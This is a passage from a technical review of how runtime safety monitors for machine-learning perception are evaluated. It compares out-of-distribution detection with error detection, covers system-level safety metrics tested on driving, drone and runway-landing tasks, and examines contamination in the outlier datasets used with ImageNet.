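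Identifying a model's errors also requires knowing the correct answers. Guérin and colleagues consider this easy because research datasets come with labels. It is harder for a team with its own road footage, which can identify night-time images by their timestamps but has to label the objects in them by hand. Even with labels, it is not always clear whether the network made an error. Guérin's group asks whether one of the brightest images still shows a dog. If people can't tell, they can't say whether the network was wrong. Traub and colleagues found that the ordinary CIFAR-10 images behind the most confident "errors" were often ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

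Finally, some systems need to find new classes for their own sake. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky mention systems that collect examples of unfamiliar objects to learn them. Such systems have little use for a correctly classified photograph in an unusual style or a misclassified image of a familiar class.

These are good reasons to keep OOD data in the tests, as Guérin's group also recommends, but weaker reasons to score a monitor mainly on OOD labels if it only has to stop errors. Labelling the data with correct outputs costs money, but without those labels a team doesn't know how often its network fails in the dark, with or without a monitor.

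### Whether OOD detectors answer the right question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, keeping OOD detection as a goal and blaming the methods. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its internal values for the two largely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis monitor had an AUROC of only 0.537.

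Monitors that read the outputs have a different problem, because they measure the network's uncertainty about which label to give. ImageNet photographs with several objects cause this uncertainty even though they are ID, and the AUROC for separating them from new-class images was only about 0.6. This helps explain the FD-Shifts results, since uncertainty about the label is good evidence that the answer may be wrong but poor evidence that the image is unfamiliar.

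Larger networks reduce these problems slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both ID and new-class images, using features from the largest DINOv2 network. Its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than five points below perfect. They advise developers to decide first whether they want to detect a change or cope with it. For noisy images or scans from another hospital, a network that still gives the right answer may be better than a monitor that raises an alarm.

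An OOD alarm also reveals little about what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that monitors for CIFAR-10 networks separated most OOD data from ID data well, but gave similar scores to very different kinds of OOD data. A CIFAR-10 classifier may still recognise a flipped image of a familiar object, but it can't label a butterfly correctly because CIFAR-10 has no butterfly class.

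OOD scores can still help to catch errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls OMS monitoring a refinement of OOD monitoring and notes that many OOD detectors can do both. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence from language models. It adds two OOD scores to guard models, which flag unsafe conversations. One score is a Mahalanobis distance, and the other is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Together they raised the average share of failures caught by seven percentage points and helped on every dataset but one. The failures in this test were deliberately unlike the training data, so the gain would probably be smaller for mistakes on familiar inputs.

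## The view that the whole system should be scored

In a vehicle, some errors are more harmful than others and rejections are not always safe, but scoring a monitor on model errors ignores these differences. A car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 may drive into crossing traffic, whereas one that reads a limit of 30 as a limit of 20 only slows down. Some errors have no effect, and Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a tree for a street lamp. A needless rejection may cause a brief delay or may stop a car in fast traffic.

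*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing how the whole system behaves with and without the monitor. It treats error scoring as one special case of a broader method. The paper has the same four authors as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

The method gives every state z of the system and its surroundings two scores. The safety reward r_S(z) is high during normal driving and very low in a collision. The mission reward r_M(z) measures progress on the task. When the network f receives an input x at time t, the states that follow depend on its prediction and on whether the monitor m rejects it. The sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode, at time T, is called the return:

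R_S(x; f, m) = r_S(z_t+1) + … + r_S(z_T)

R_M(x; f, m) = r_M(z_t+1) + … + r_M(z_T)

R_S(x; f) is the safety return without a monitor, and R_S(x; Ω) is the safety return with a perfect network Ω.

Ideally, an evaluator would average these returns over the whole operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Nobody can list all those situations or predict how each would unfold, so Guerin and colleagues estimate the returns on n labelled test inputs:

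Safety Gain: SG = (1/n) Σ_i [R_S(x_i; f, m) − R_S(x_i; f)]

Residual Hazard: RH = (1/n) Σ_i [R_S(x_i; Ω) − R_S(x_i; f, m)]

Availability Cost: AC = (1/n) Σ_i [R_M(x_i; f) − R_M(x_i; f, m)]

Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost is the useful operation lost. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network, so their sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same network and dataset. Readers can use this to check published results.

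Error scoring follows from a simple choice of returns. Let the safety return be 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong prediction and 1 otherwise, and let the mission return be 0 if it rejects a right prediction and 1 otherwise. Then

SG = TP / n, RH = FN / n, AC = FP / n

Dividing SG by the network's error rate, (TP + FN) / n, gives recall. Dividing AC by the share of correct predictions, (FP + TN) / n, gives the false positive rate. Replacing "wrong" with "OOD" and "right" with "ID" gives OOD scoring.

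With other returns, a needless rejection can count as a danger. Suppose SMIRK's network reports 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of which are really traffic cones. If needless braking is a harm of 0.5 and failing to brake for a real pedestrian is a harm of 1, the hazard without a monitor is 100 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.05.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cones rejected | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
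| Real pedestrians rejected | 10 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Residual Hazard | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Safety Gain | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Monitor B makes the car more dangerous than having no monitor, despite a false positive rate below 5%. The risk-coverage curve would not show this even with errors weighted by harm, because it includes only the errors among accepted predictions.

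### A chance-level monitor in the classification test

Guerin and colleagues tried the metrics on three tasks. The first used CIFAR-10 images and copies with altered brightness to compare two monitors that detect outliers among internal features, one using features from the classifier and the other using features from a separate autoencoder. Under OOD scoring, the autoencoder monitor had a much higher Safety Gain. Under error scoring, its Safety Gain was also higher (0.184 against 0.074), but so was its Availability Cost (0.304 against 0.154).

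The researchers attribute the autoencoder monitor's higher AC to its lack of information about the classifier's predictions, but converting their results to rates suggests otherwise. The autoencoder monitor rejected 57% of errors and 45% of correct predictions. The classifier-based monitor rejected 23% of each, so it was no better than chance at catching errors and had a lower AC only because it rejected fewer images. SG and AC are therefore easier to interpret alongside the rejection rates for errors and correct predictions.

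### Pedestrian avoidance and drone landing

The driving test took place in CARLA, the simulator that SiMOOD also uses. A car is driving along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its object detector finds a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor raises an alarm if image contrast falls too low or if detected objects appear too suddenly to be plausible, and any alarm stops the car. Guerin and colleagues ran the scenario 53 times, for 220 frames each, with 12 kinds of image fault such as smoke, sun flare and missing colour channels.

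In the drone test, a drone that has lost its position must land in a city. A network assigns a class to every pixel of a low-resolution image, and the drone looks for circular zones free of roads and buildings. The monitor rechecks each candidate zone at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden pixel. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 70 aerial images plus five altered versions of each, 420 in all. Availability Cost does not apply because a safe landing is the only goal.

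The researchers scored both tests twice, once on errors and once on what happened to the system. The last column is SG / (SG + RH).

| Test | What counts as a hazard | SG | RH | AC | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | A frame with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Pedestrian | A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Drone | An unsafe candidate zone | 0.805 | 0.195 | – | 81% |
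| Drone | Landing in a worse zone than necessary | 0.108 | 0.212 | – | 34% |

Availability Cost rises from 0.065 to 0.800 mostly because the two scoring methods count different things. Under error scoring, a needless alarm loses one frame out of 220. Under accident scoring, an alarm ends the drive, so an alarm at frame 44 loses the remaining 176 frames, or 80% of the run. This applies even to an alarm about a real detection error, which adds nothing to Availability Cost under error scoring. The two values are therefore not on the same scale, although both run from 0 to 1.

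The figure of 0.800 also depends on the fallback action. A car with the same monitor would lose far less if it slowed down and then drove on once the image cleared.

The safety results differ because error scoring counts a missed or falsely detected object in any frame, whereas only errors around the time the pedestrian steps out can cause a collision. Accidents happened in eight of the 53 runs (15%). The monitor prevented half of them, but that is only four accidents.

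In the drone test, error scoring ignores good zones that the monitor rejects by mistake. The system-level score takes them into account by rating the zone where the drone finally lands. The rating is 0 if the zone contains a forbidden pixel, and otherwise

κ + (1 − κ) × (1 − average hazard of the pixels)

where κ sets a gap between safe and unsafe zones. With κ = 0.5, a zone with an average hazard of 0.2 scores 0.9. If the monitor wrongly rejects that zone and the drone parachutes onto a road, the score drops to 0, and the Safety Gain for that image is −0.9.

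The fall in Safety Gain (SG) from 0.805 to 0.108 exaggerates the difference, though. SG and RH sum to 1 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. A sum of 1 would ordinarily mean that every candidate zone was unsafe, but the researchers probably divided by the number of unsafe candidates only, which would make 0.805 a recall. The share of hazard removed is a fairer comparison, and it still falls by more than half, from 81% to 34%.

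### Three monitors in series for runway detection

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses the three metrics to test monitors for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. Each image passes through up to three monitors:

1. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is where the system is meant to work. It ignores the image and compares position and attitude readings with fixed ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees.
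2. The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
3. The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the network is wrong. It is a version of Outside-the-Box, built from the network's correct detections, and it runs after the network.

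An ODD monitor uses fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify, but the rules are hard to write. Some researchers define an ODD by system variables such as position and speed, others by properties of the images, and the two definitions may not match.

The images came from LARD, a runway dataset generated largely with Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of its 12,212 training images were inside the landing ranges, so the researchers discarded the rest. They tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway, places it too inaccurately or reports a false one. Without a monitor, the network made errors on 20.2% of images, so the baseline hazard is 0.202. The last two columns below give the results as rates.

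| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together the monitors reject about half of the errors, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. The researchers conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But independent monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would show the same pattern, with separate gains adding up to 0.101 and a combined gain of 0.086. Only the OMS monitor is clearly better than chance on these images.

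This is partly unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce limits rather than find errors. Guerin and colleagues define their metrics as averages over the ODD, so images from outside it arguably don't belong in the test. Without those images, the ODD monitor would have no Availability Cost and no Safety Gain.

Another experiment applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths, giving 15 settings. The position and attitude readings stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of the corruptions. These are five of the settings.

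| Corruption | Hazard without a monitor | OOD monitor: SG | OOD monitor: AC | OMS monitor: SG | OMS monitor: AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Fog, strong | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

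The OOD monitor caught every error on noisy images by rejecting practically all of them. With mild noise, it rejected more than 99% of the images the network got right. The researchers find this acceptable because such corruption is rare. On medium frosted blur, the OOD monitor did worse than chance, rejecting 16% of errors and 22% of correct predictions.

The OMS monitor failed badly on strong noise, where it rejected 6% of errors and 46% of correct predictions. This is probably because it checks the features of each detected runway, so it may have nothing to check when the network misses the runway altogether.

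The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They also calculate returns one image at a time, so SG equals TP / n. This is still error scoring, even though the metrics are system-level. A runway missed from three nautical miles away counts as much as one missed from 150 metres, and an isolated bad frame counts as much as one frame of a long failure.

### Separating harmful errors from harmless ones

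Salvi, Trapp and Weiss come closer to scoring harm in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), though they also work with single images. Their monitor learns readable "fuzzy" rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to failures of an object detector. They scored it once on all missed objects and once only on hazardous misses, where the detector missed a stopped car directly ahead.

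The fuzzy monitor's Safety Gain for hazardous misses was 0, so it caught none of them. Its Availability Cost for these misses was only 0.032, compared with 0.431 for a monitor that guessed at random, because it rarely raised an alarm. The paper nevertheless concludes that the fuzzy monitor protects the car without making it much less available.

The results also fail the check on SG + RH. For all missed objects, the sum should be the same for every monitor, but it ranges from 0.396 to 0.475. The monitors may have run on different images, or some of the values may be wrong. Either way, the results are a poor basis for ranking the monitors.

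### Returns, simulators and transfer

One objection is that the evaluator chooses the returns and can therefore influence the result. In the SMIRK example, monitor B's Safety Gain would change from −0.01 to +0.02 if needless braking counted as much as a missed pedestrian. Guerin and colleagues reply that every evaluation involves such assumptions, usually unstated. Evaluators who use plain recall assume that all errors are equally harmful, which is also a choice of returns, and a less plausible one for a car. Safety engineers can challenge returns that are stated, but stated returns may still be wrong, so evaluators should set them before the test and show how the results change under other reasonable values.

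A more practical weakness is the reliance on simulation. To measure what a monitor changes, researchers have to replay the same scene with and without it, which is rarely possible on a real road. The simulator's simplifications therefore affect the score. Guerin and colleagues assumed that the car could stop from one frame to the next, which makes late alarms look more useful than they would be in reality. Their safety reward counted only collisions with the pedestrian, so the Safety Gain would have been the same if another car had hit the stopped car from behind. They also tested only one driving scenario.

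The results do not transfer between systems either. Guerin and colleagues say their metrics are valid only for a particular network in a particular application, and they consider application-independent evaluation unrealistic for safety-critical systems. A team would have to repeat the evaluation after retraining the network or changing the fallback action. This limits what any common suite can offer, although Guerin and colleagues would still like a shared set of realistic scenarios for comparing monitors.

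### Test data that represent the ODD

The formulas give every test input the same weight, so the results apply to real operation only if the test data contain the same mix of conditions. The runway study's OOD monitor would have a Safety Gain of 0.04 and an Availability Cost of 0.16 if 1% of landings took place in strong fog and the rest resembled the ordinary test images. If half of the landings took place in strong fog, the values would be 0.16 and 0.41. Guerin and colleagues assume that their datasets are representative and warn that a real safety case would need strong evidence for this.

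The runway study shows how hard it is even to match the data to a written ODD. Its ODD requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the LARD data do not record the weather, so the ODD monitor checks only position and attitude. The foggy test images fall outside the written ODD, but the study uses them to test the OOD monitor, whose targets it defines as unfamiliar images inside the ODD.

Evaluating a monitor on rare hazards also requires a lot of data. In the test by Salvi and colleagues, only about 0.5% of images, roughly a dozen, contained a hazardous miss. Estimating a monitor's recall to within ten percentage points takes about 100 hazardous misses, or some 20,000 images at that rate.

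The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to address these questions in its guidance on machine learning. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the agency defines the ODD as the conditions a machine-learning component is designed for, including limits on environment, location and time of day. It recommends collecting training data that represent the ODD and stresses the need for OOD monitoring. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance sets high-level objectives but gives developers little help in defining the ODD or deriving requirements for the network from it.

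Binding rules are still being prepared. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. The agency's latest draft guidance, from June 2026, also covers advanced automation in which the human user may be absent during operation. Such systems cannot rely on handing control to a pilot on board, so developers will have to show that whatever the aircraft does after a rejection is safe.

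## Disagreement over which outlier datasets to use

Every benchmark needs outliers, and most researchers take them from public image collections. They disagree about these collections mainly when ImageNet-1K is the ID data, because its 1,000 classes cover so much of everyday life that photographs without any of them are hard to find.

### Familiar objects in outlier datasets

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each OOD dataset that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases. In three of the datasets, more than half the images were ID.

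In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) later used the cleaned samples to measure how much the ID images in outlier datasets affect results. The table shows the share of ID images in each dataset, then the FPR95 of EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, on the full dataset and on the cleaned sample. FPR95 here is the share of supposed outliers accepted as ID, and each value is for whichever of 21 monitors did best.

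| OOD dataset | ID images | FPR95, full dataset | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
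| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Cleaning lowered FPR95 on every dataset, from 22.6% to 12.2% on average. SSB-hard matters most for current research because OpenOOD uses it as near OOD data for ImageNet.

Some of the contamination is visible in the class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. The rest is incidental, such as the zebras among the "striped" pictures in Textures, and finding it requires looking at the images.

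Contamination can also make a better network look worse. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet-1K class, and the evaluation counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the evaluation counted this as a correct rejection. The effect also varies between monitors. Cleaning Species lowered a vision transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with the softmax monitor and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis.

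The contaminated images are not ordinary ID images, though. If a is the share of them that EVA02-L's monitor accepted on Places, then

0.595 × a + 0.405 × 9.2% = 25.3%

which gives a = 36%. The same calculation for Species gives 59%. Both are well below the 95% for normal ID images, although these are rough estimates, since the cleaned samples are small and the best monitor changed after cleaning. In many of these pictures the familiar object is probably small or half hidden, and the network may misclassify them. A monitor meant to stop errors would then be right to reject them. For error scoring, it would be better to relabel such images with every correct class than to delete them.

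### Two hand-checked replacements

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed, or might have shown, part of an ID object. They also interpreted the ID classes broadly. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet-1K has an "orangutan" class, even though the scientific name given there covers only the Bornean species.

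They recommend reporting results for each class, since averages hide large differences. The best combination of network and monitor, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis, accepted 98% of images of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of images of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels.

NINCO comes with 17 synthetic "unit tests", a small-scale use of generated faults. Each has 400 simple images, such as plain black ones, and a monitor fails if its false positive rate exceeds 10%, meaning that it accepts more than 40 images. Mahalanobis, its "relative" variant and ViM, which combines hidden values with outputs, did well on photographs, but each failed more than one test on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image, while the softmax monitor rejected them all. A broken or covered camera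 might well produce such images.

ImageNet-OOD, which Yang and colleagues built to compare OOD detection with error detection, is over five times as large as NINCO. They drew its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, and removed several kinds of doubtful class:

- Broader and narrower versions of ID classes, such as "frozen dessert", since ice cream is an ID class.
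- All living things, because the word hierarchy behind ImageNet handles them inconsistently. It doesn't list cattle as herbivores, for example.
- Classes that might count as familiar if the network has learned broad categories. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may really separate animals from vehicles, so a cat might not be new to it.
- Classes that people can't tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins.

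Selecting the final classes took 20 hours of manual work, and a last check for mislabelled images took another six. If one person did that check, they reviewed about one and a half images per second, so the check was probably less thorough than NINCO's.

The two sets also test different things. More than half of NINCO's classes come from Species or iNaturalist and show living things, but ImageNet-OOD has no classes of living things. A wildlife camera needs a test like NINCO, while ImageNet-OOD is a better test for a household robot.

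*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) raises another objection to ImageNet-OOD. Many modern networks are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so they may already have seen the supposed outliers. The worry is reasonable, but when Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for this effect on NINCO, they found no substantial difference between classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and classes that don't.

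### Familiar classes in the monitor's own data

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a data leak that affects monitors fitted to training images, such as Mahalanobis and KNN. The leak occurs when a researcher who wants a hard test declares one of the trained classes OOD but leaves its images in the fitting data. The monitor correctly scores the class as familiar, and the benchmark counts this as a failure. In a test on scanned documents, this mistake gave a monitor an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, well below chance. When Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

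Balachandran's audit raises an alarm when two things are true of a dataset pair:

- A simple classifier trained with ID and OOD labels separates the two sets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
- Mahalanobis and KNN, which never see OOD labels, both have an AUROC below 0.65.

A trained class in the fitting data produces this combination because the network has learned to separate it from the other classes, but the monitor has learned to accept it. In a trial with 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean settings, the audit caught 18 leaks and raised one false alarm. Refitting the monitor without the suspect class and checking whether its AUROC jumps was slower but more reliable.

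In July 2026, Balachandran reported results for 24 standard pairs, which are 12 combinations of small-image datasets, each tested on two network designs. Only one raised an alarm, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Balachandran considers it a false alarm, arguing that CIFAR-100's narrow classes cover CIFAR-10's broad ones and make the pair very hard. But if CIFAR-100's classes do cover CIFAR-10's, the pair is contaminated under NINCO's standard.

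The clean result was to be expected, because this leak cannot arise when the outliers come from a separate dataset, as they did in all 24 pairs. The leak is a risk in benchmarks that split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, as four of the nine in the first version of OpenOOD do.

The audit also misses familiar objects in the OOD images. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, yet the pair passed because the better monitor had an AUROC of 0.77 on one network and 0.80 on the other. If all ten classes are the same size, a monitor that detected the unfamiliar class perfectly would still need an AUROC of (0.77 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.74 on the nine familiar ones to reach 0.77 overall. The monitors were therefore mostly detecting something other than new classes, presumably differences in how the two sets of photographs were made.

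### Grading difficulty for each network

Contamination with ID images can make an outlier dataset look harder than it is. The classes in SSB-easy and SSB-hard were chosen by their distance from ImageNet-1K in a hierarchy of word meanings. On the full datasets, EVA02-L had a similar FPR95 on SSB-easy (30.0%) and SSB-hard (33.1%). On the cleaned samples, its FPR95 was 7.3% on SSB-easy and 24.0% on SSB-hard, so most of the apparent difficulty of SSB-easy came from ID images.

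Even with clean data, "near" and "far" are crude labels, because a dataset can be harder for one network than for others. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O and found that the ResNet-50 its creators had set out to fool did worst. Their own framework, C-OOD, makes a separate test for each combination of network f and confidence score κ:

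1. Start with ImageNet-21K and remove the ImageNet-1K classes, their broader and narrower relatives, and classes that usually appear with an ID object, such as pool tables with pool balls. Keep classes with at least 200 images.
2. Give each remaining class c a severity score, which is the average confidence on 150 of its images: s(c) = (1/150) Σ κ(x). A high score means that the network is confident about images it can't classify correctly.
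3. Sort the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list. Each position of the window is a possible test.
4. Choose 11 positions at equal steps, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10). Test the network on 50 new images from each class.

Developers can then look at the level that suits their application. This is useful for a network like CLIP, whose best version had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other networks but was below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suggest that CLIP, which matches images to text, confuses similar names such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly".

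Most OOD classes appeared at every difficulty level for at least one network, so how difficult a class is depends largely on the network. The few exceptions included the viceroy, which looks very much like the monarch. Every network classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

All networks did little better than chance at level 10, but some of that result may come from contamination. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 38.2% of the C-OOD images they checked, such as oranges on orange trees. A good network is confident about such images, so their classes get high severity scores and tend to end up in the hardest levels.

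### Comparisons when each network has its own test

If network A has an AUROC of 0.90 at level 5 and network B has 0.85, A is not necessarily better, because the two were probably tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues argue that comparisons are still possible at level 10. Let Z be A's hardest classes and K be B's, and suppose that A does better on Z than B does on K. No set is harder for A than Z, so

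AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K)

and A beats B on K. A mirror-image argument applies at level 0.

Even when all the conditions hold, this argument does not rule out A beating B on K but losing on Z. For example, A could score 0.80 on K and 0.60 on Z, while B scores 0.55 on K and 0.90 on Z. The argument also doesn't cover levels 1 to 9.

Its first step isn't guaranteed either, because the framework selects classes by average confidence, and the set with the highest average confidence may not have the lowest AUROC. If every ID image scores 0.9, a group of outliers that all score 0.85 counts as harder than a group in which half score 1.0 and half score 0.5, since the averages are 0.85 and 0.75. Yet the monitor separates the first group perfectly from the ID images and has an AUROC of only 0.5 on the second. Such extremes are unlikely with 1,000 classes in each group, but the inequality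 is an approximation.

The same problem affects comparisons between monitors. When Galil and colleagues compared ODIN with the softmax score, they selected new classes for ODIN, because classes chosen to be hard for softmax might have favoured ODIN. This is fair to both methods, but an engineer choosing between them for a particular network needs to know which catches more of the same outliers. Testing both monitors on both sets of classes would show this.

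Galil and colleagues report that networks rank similarly across difficulty levels, so testing on a few levels is usually enough. This is true in the middle of the range, where the rank correlation between levels 1 and 8 is 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order). But the correlation with level 10 is only 0.58 for level 5 and 0.38 for level 0, so a benchmark meant to compare networks on the hardest outliers has to include them.

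### Cues from the camera and the processing

Monitors may respond to where an image comes from instead of what it shows. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing ImageNet-OOD's new classes in a familiar style with ImageNet-R's familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. They used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K image. At equal distances, the newer monitors detected the unfamiliar styles better than the unfamiliar classes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich made two of the monitors rate it as much less familiar, although the classifier's prediction stayed the same. The monitors reacted strongly to changes in style even when Yang and colleagues attached them to untrained networks, which have not learned any classes.

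One remedy is to take the outliers from the ID dataset itself. Rozumnyi and colleagues did this in September 2026 with Fi-ImageNet-1k, which consists of labelling mistakes in ImageNet's validation set. They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image using a description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and pictures of similar ID classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They excluded 962 images that did show an ID class and 980 unclear ones, and the remaining 655 became the benchmark. These include a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels as an electric ray, and a concert tuba labelled as a French horn.

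The table shows the best results for EVA02-L on three hand-checked datasets.

| OOD dataset | Images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

None of the 30 classifiers tested, each with 21 monitors, had an FPR95 below 64.4%. Networks that match images to text did better when the monitor also had a list of names for things outside ImageNet-1K. With names suggested by GPT-5.4, the best FPR95 was about 51%. With the correct names of the 655 outliers, it fell to 6%, so the network could tell the objects apart but the monitor had lacked the right names.

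ImageNet-OOD was collected in much the same way as ImageNet-1K, yet monitors' FPR95 on it is only slightly higher than on NINCO, so it would be wrong to conclude that monitors do well on NINCO mainly by recognising the source of its images. Fi-ImageNet-1k is different because people had already checked each of its images and accepted it as an example of an ID class. This selects for images that resemble ID classes, which probably explains much of the dataset's difficulty.

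It is also unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for the 655 images, which make up 1.3% of a test split that researchers normally use as ID data. If ImageNet's 1.28 million training images contain the same share of mistakes, a network has learned from roughly 17,000 mislabelled images, perhaps including other barbs labelled as rays. Such images belong to new classes but come from a familiar source, whereas OD-test counts anything from another source as OOD, so a monitor can't satisfy both definitions.

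### One sorting machine for every image

Krumpl and colleagues avoided mixed sources by taking all the images themselves. Their dataset, ICONIC-444, published in January 2026, has more than 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly foods such as nuts and grains. A camera in a prototype industrial sorting machine photographed the objects as they fell in front of a constant blue background. The researchers ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine after every run, which makes contamination unlikely.

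The benchmark has four tasks, ranging from separating seven kinds of almond to recognising 324 foods. Other foods count as near OOD, and non-food objects such as glass and stones count as far OOD. An "extreme" set uses photographs from ImageNet and three other public collections, and a synthetic set simulates faults such as a broken camera. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the four tasks, two network designs and three training runs. GRAM checks whether the correlations between hidden-layer values match those in the training data.

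| Monitor | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| KNN | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 36.9 | 20.4 | 23.7 |
| ODIN | 47.7 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| Energy | 59.8 | 48.6 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| ASH, better version | 62.5 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 | 62.4 |

GRAM accepted about a fifth of the non-food objects from the same machine but none of the photographs from other collections. Those photographs came from different cameras and also differ more in content, so either difference could explain the result. Testing GRAM on pictures of almonds from an ordinary camera would help to separate the two explanations. If GRAM rejected those too, it would be reacting to the camera.

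The labels "far" and "extreme" also mispredict difficulty for some monitors. Nine of the 22, including Energy and ASH, accepted more of the extreme images than of the far ones. GRAM, the best monitor overall, wrongly accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts in the almond task.

ASH performed best of six monitors on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD but ranks near the bottom here. Krumpl and colleagues attribute such reversals to the controlled images, which produce tidier hidden-layer values and so favour monitors that use those values. They also note that researchers developed many of the newer methods on ImageNet. ImageNet results are therefore a poor guide to choosing a monitor for a food sorter.

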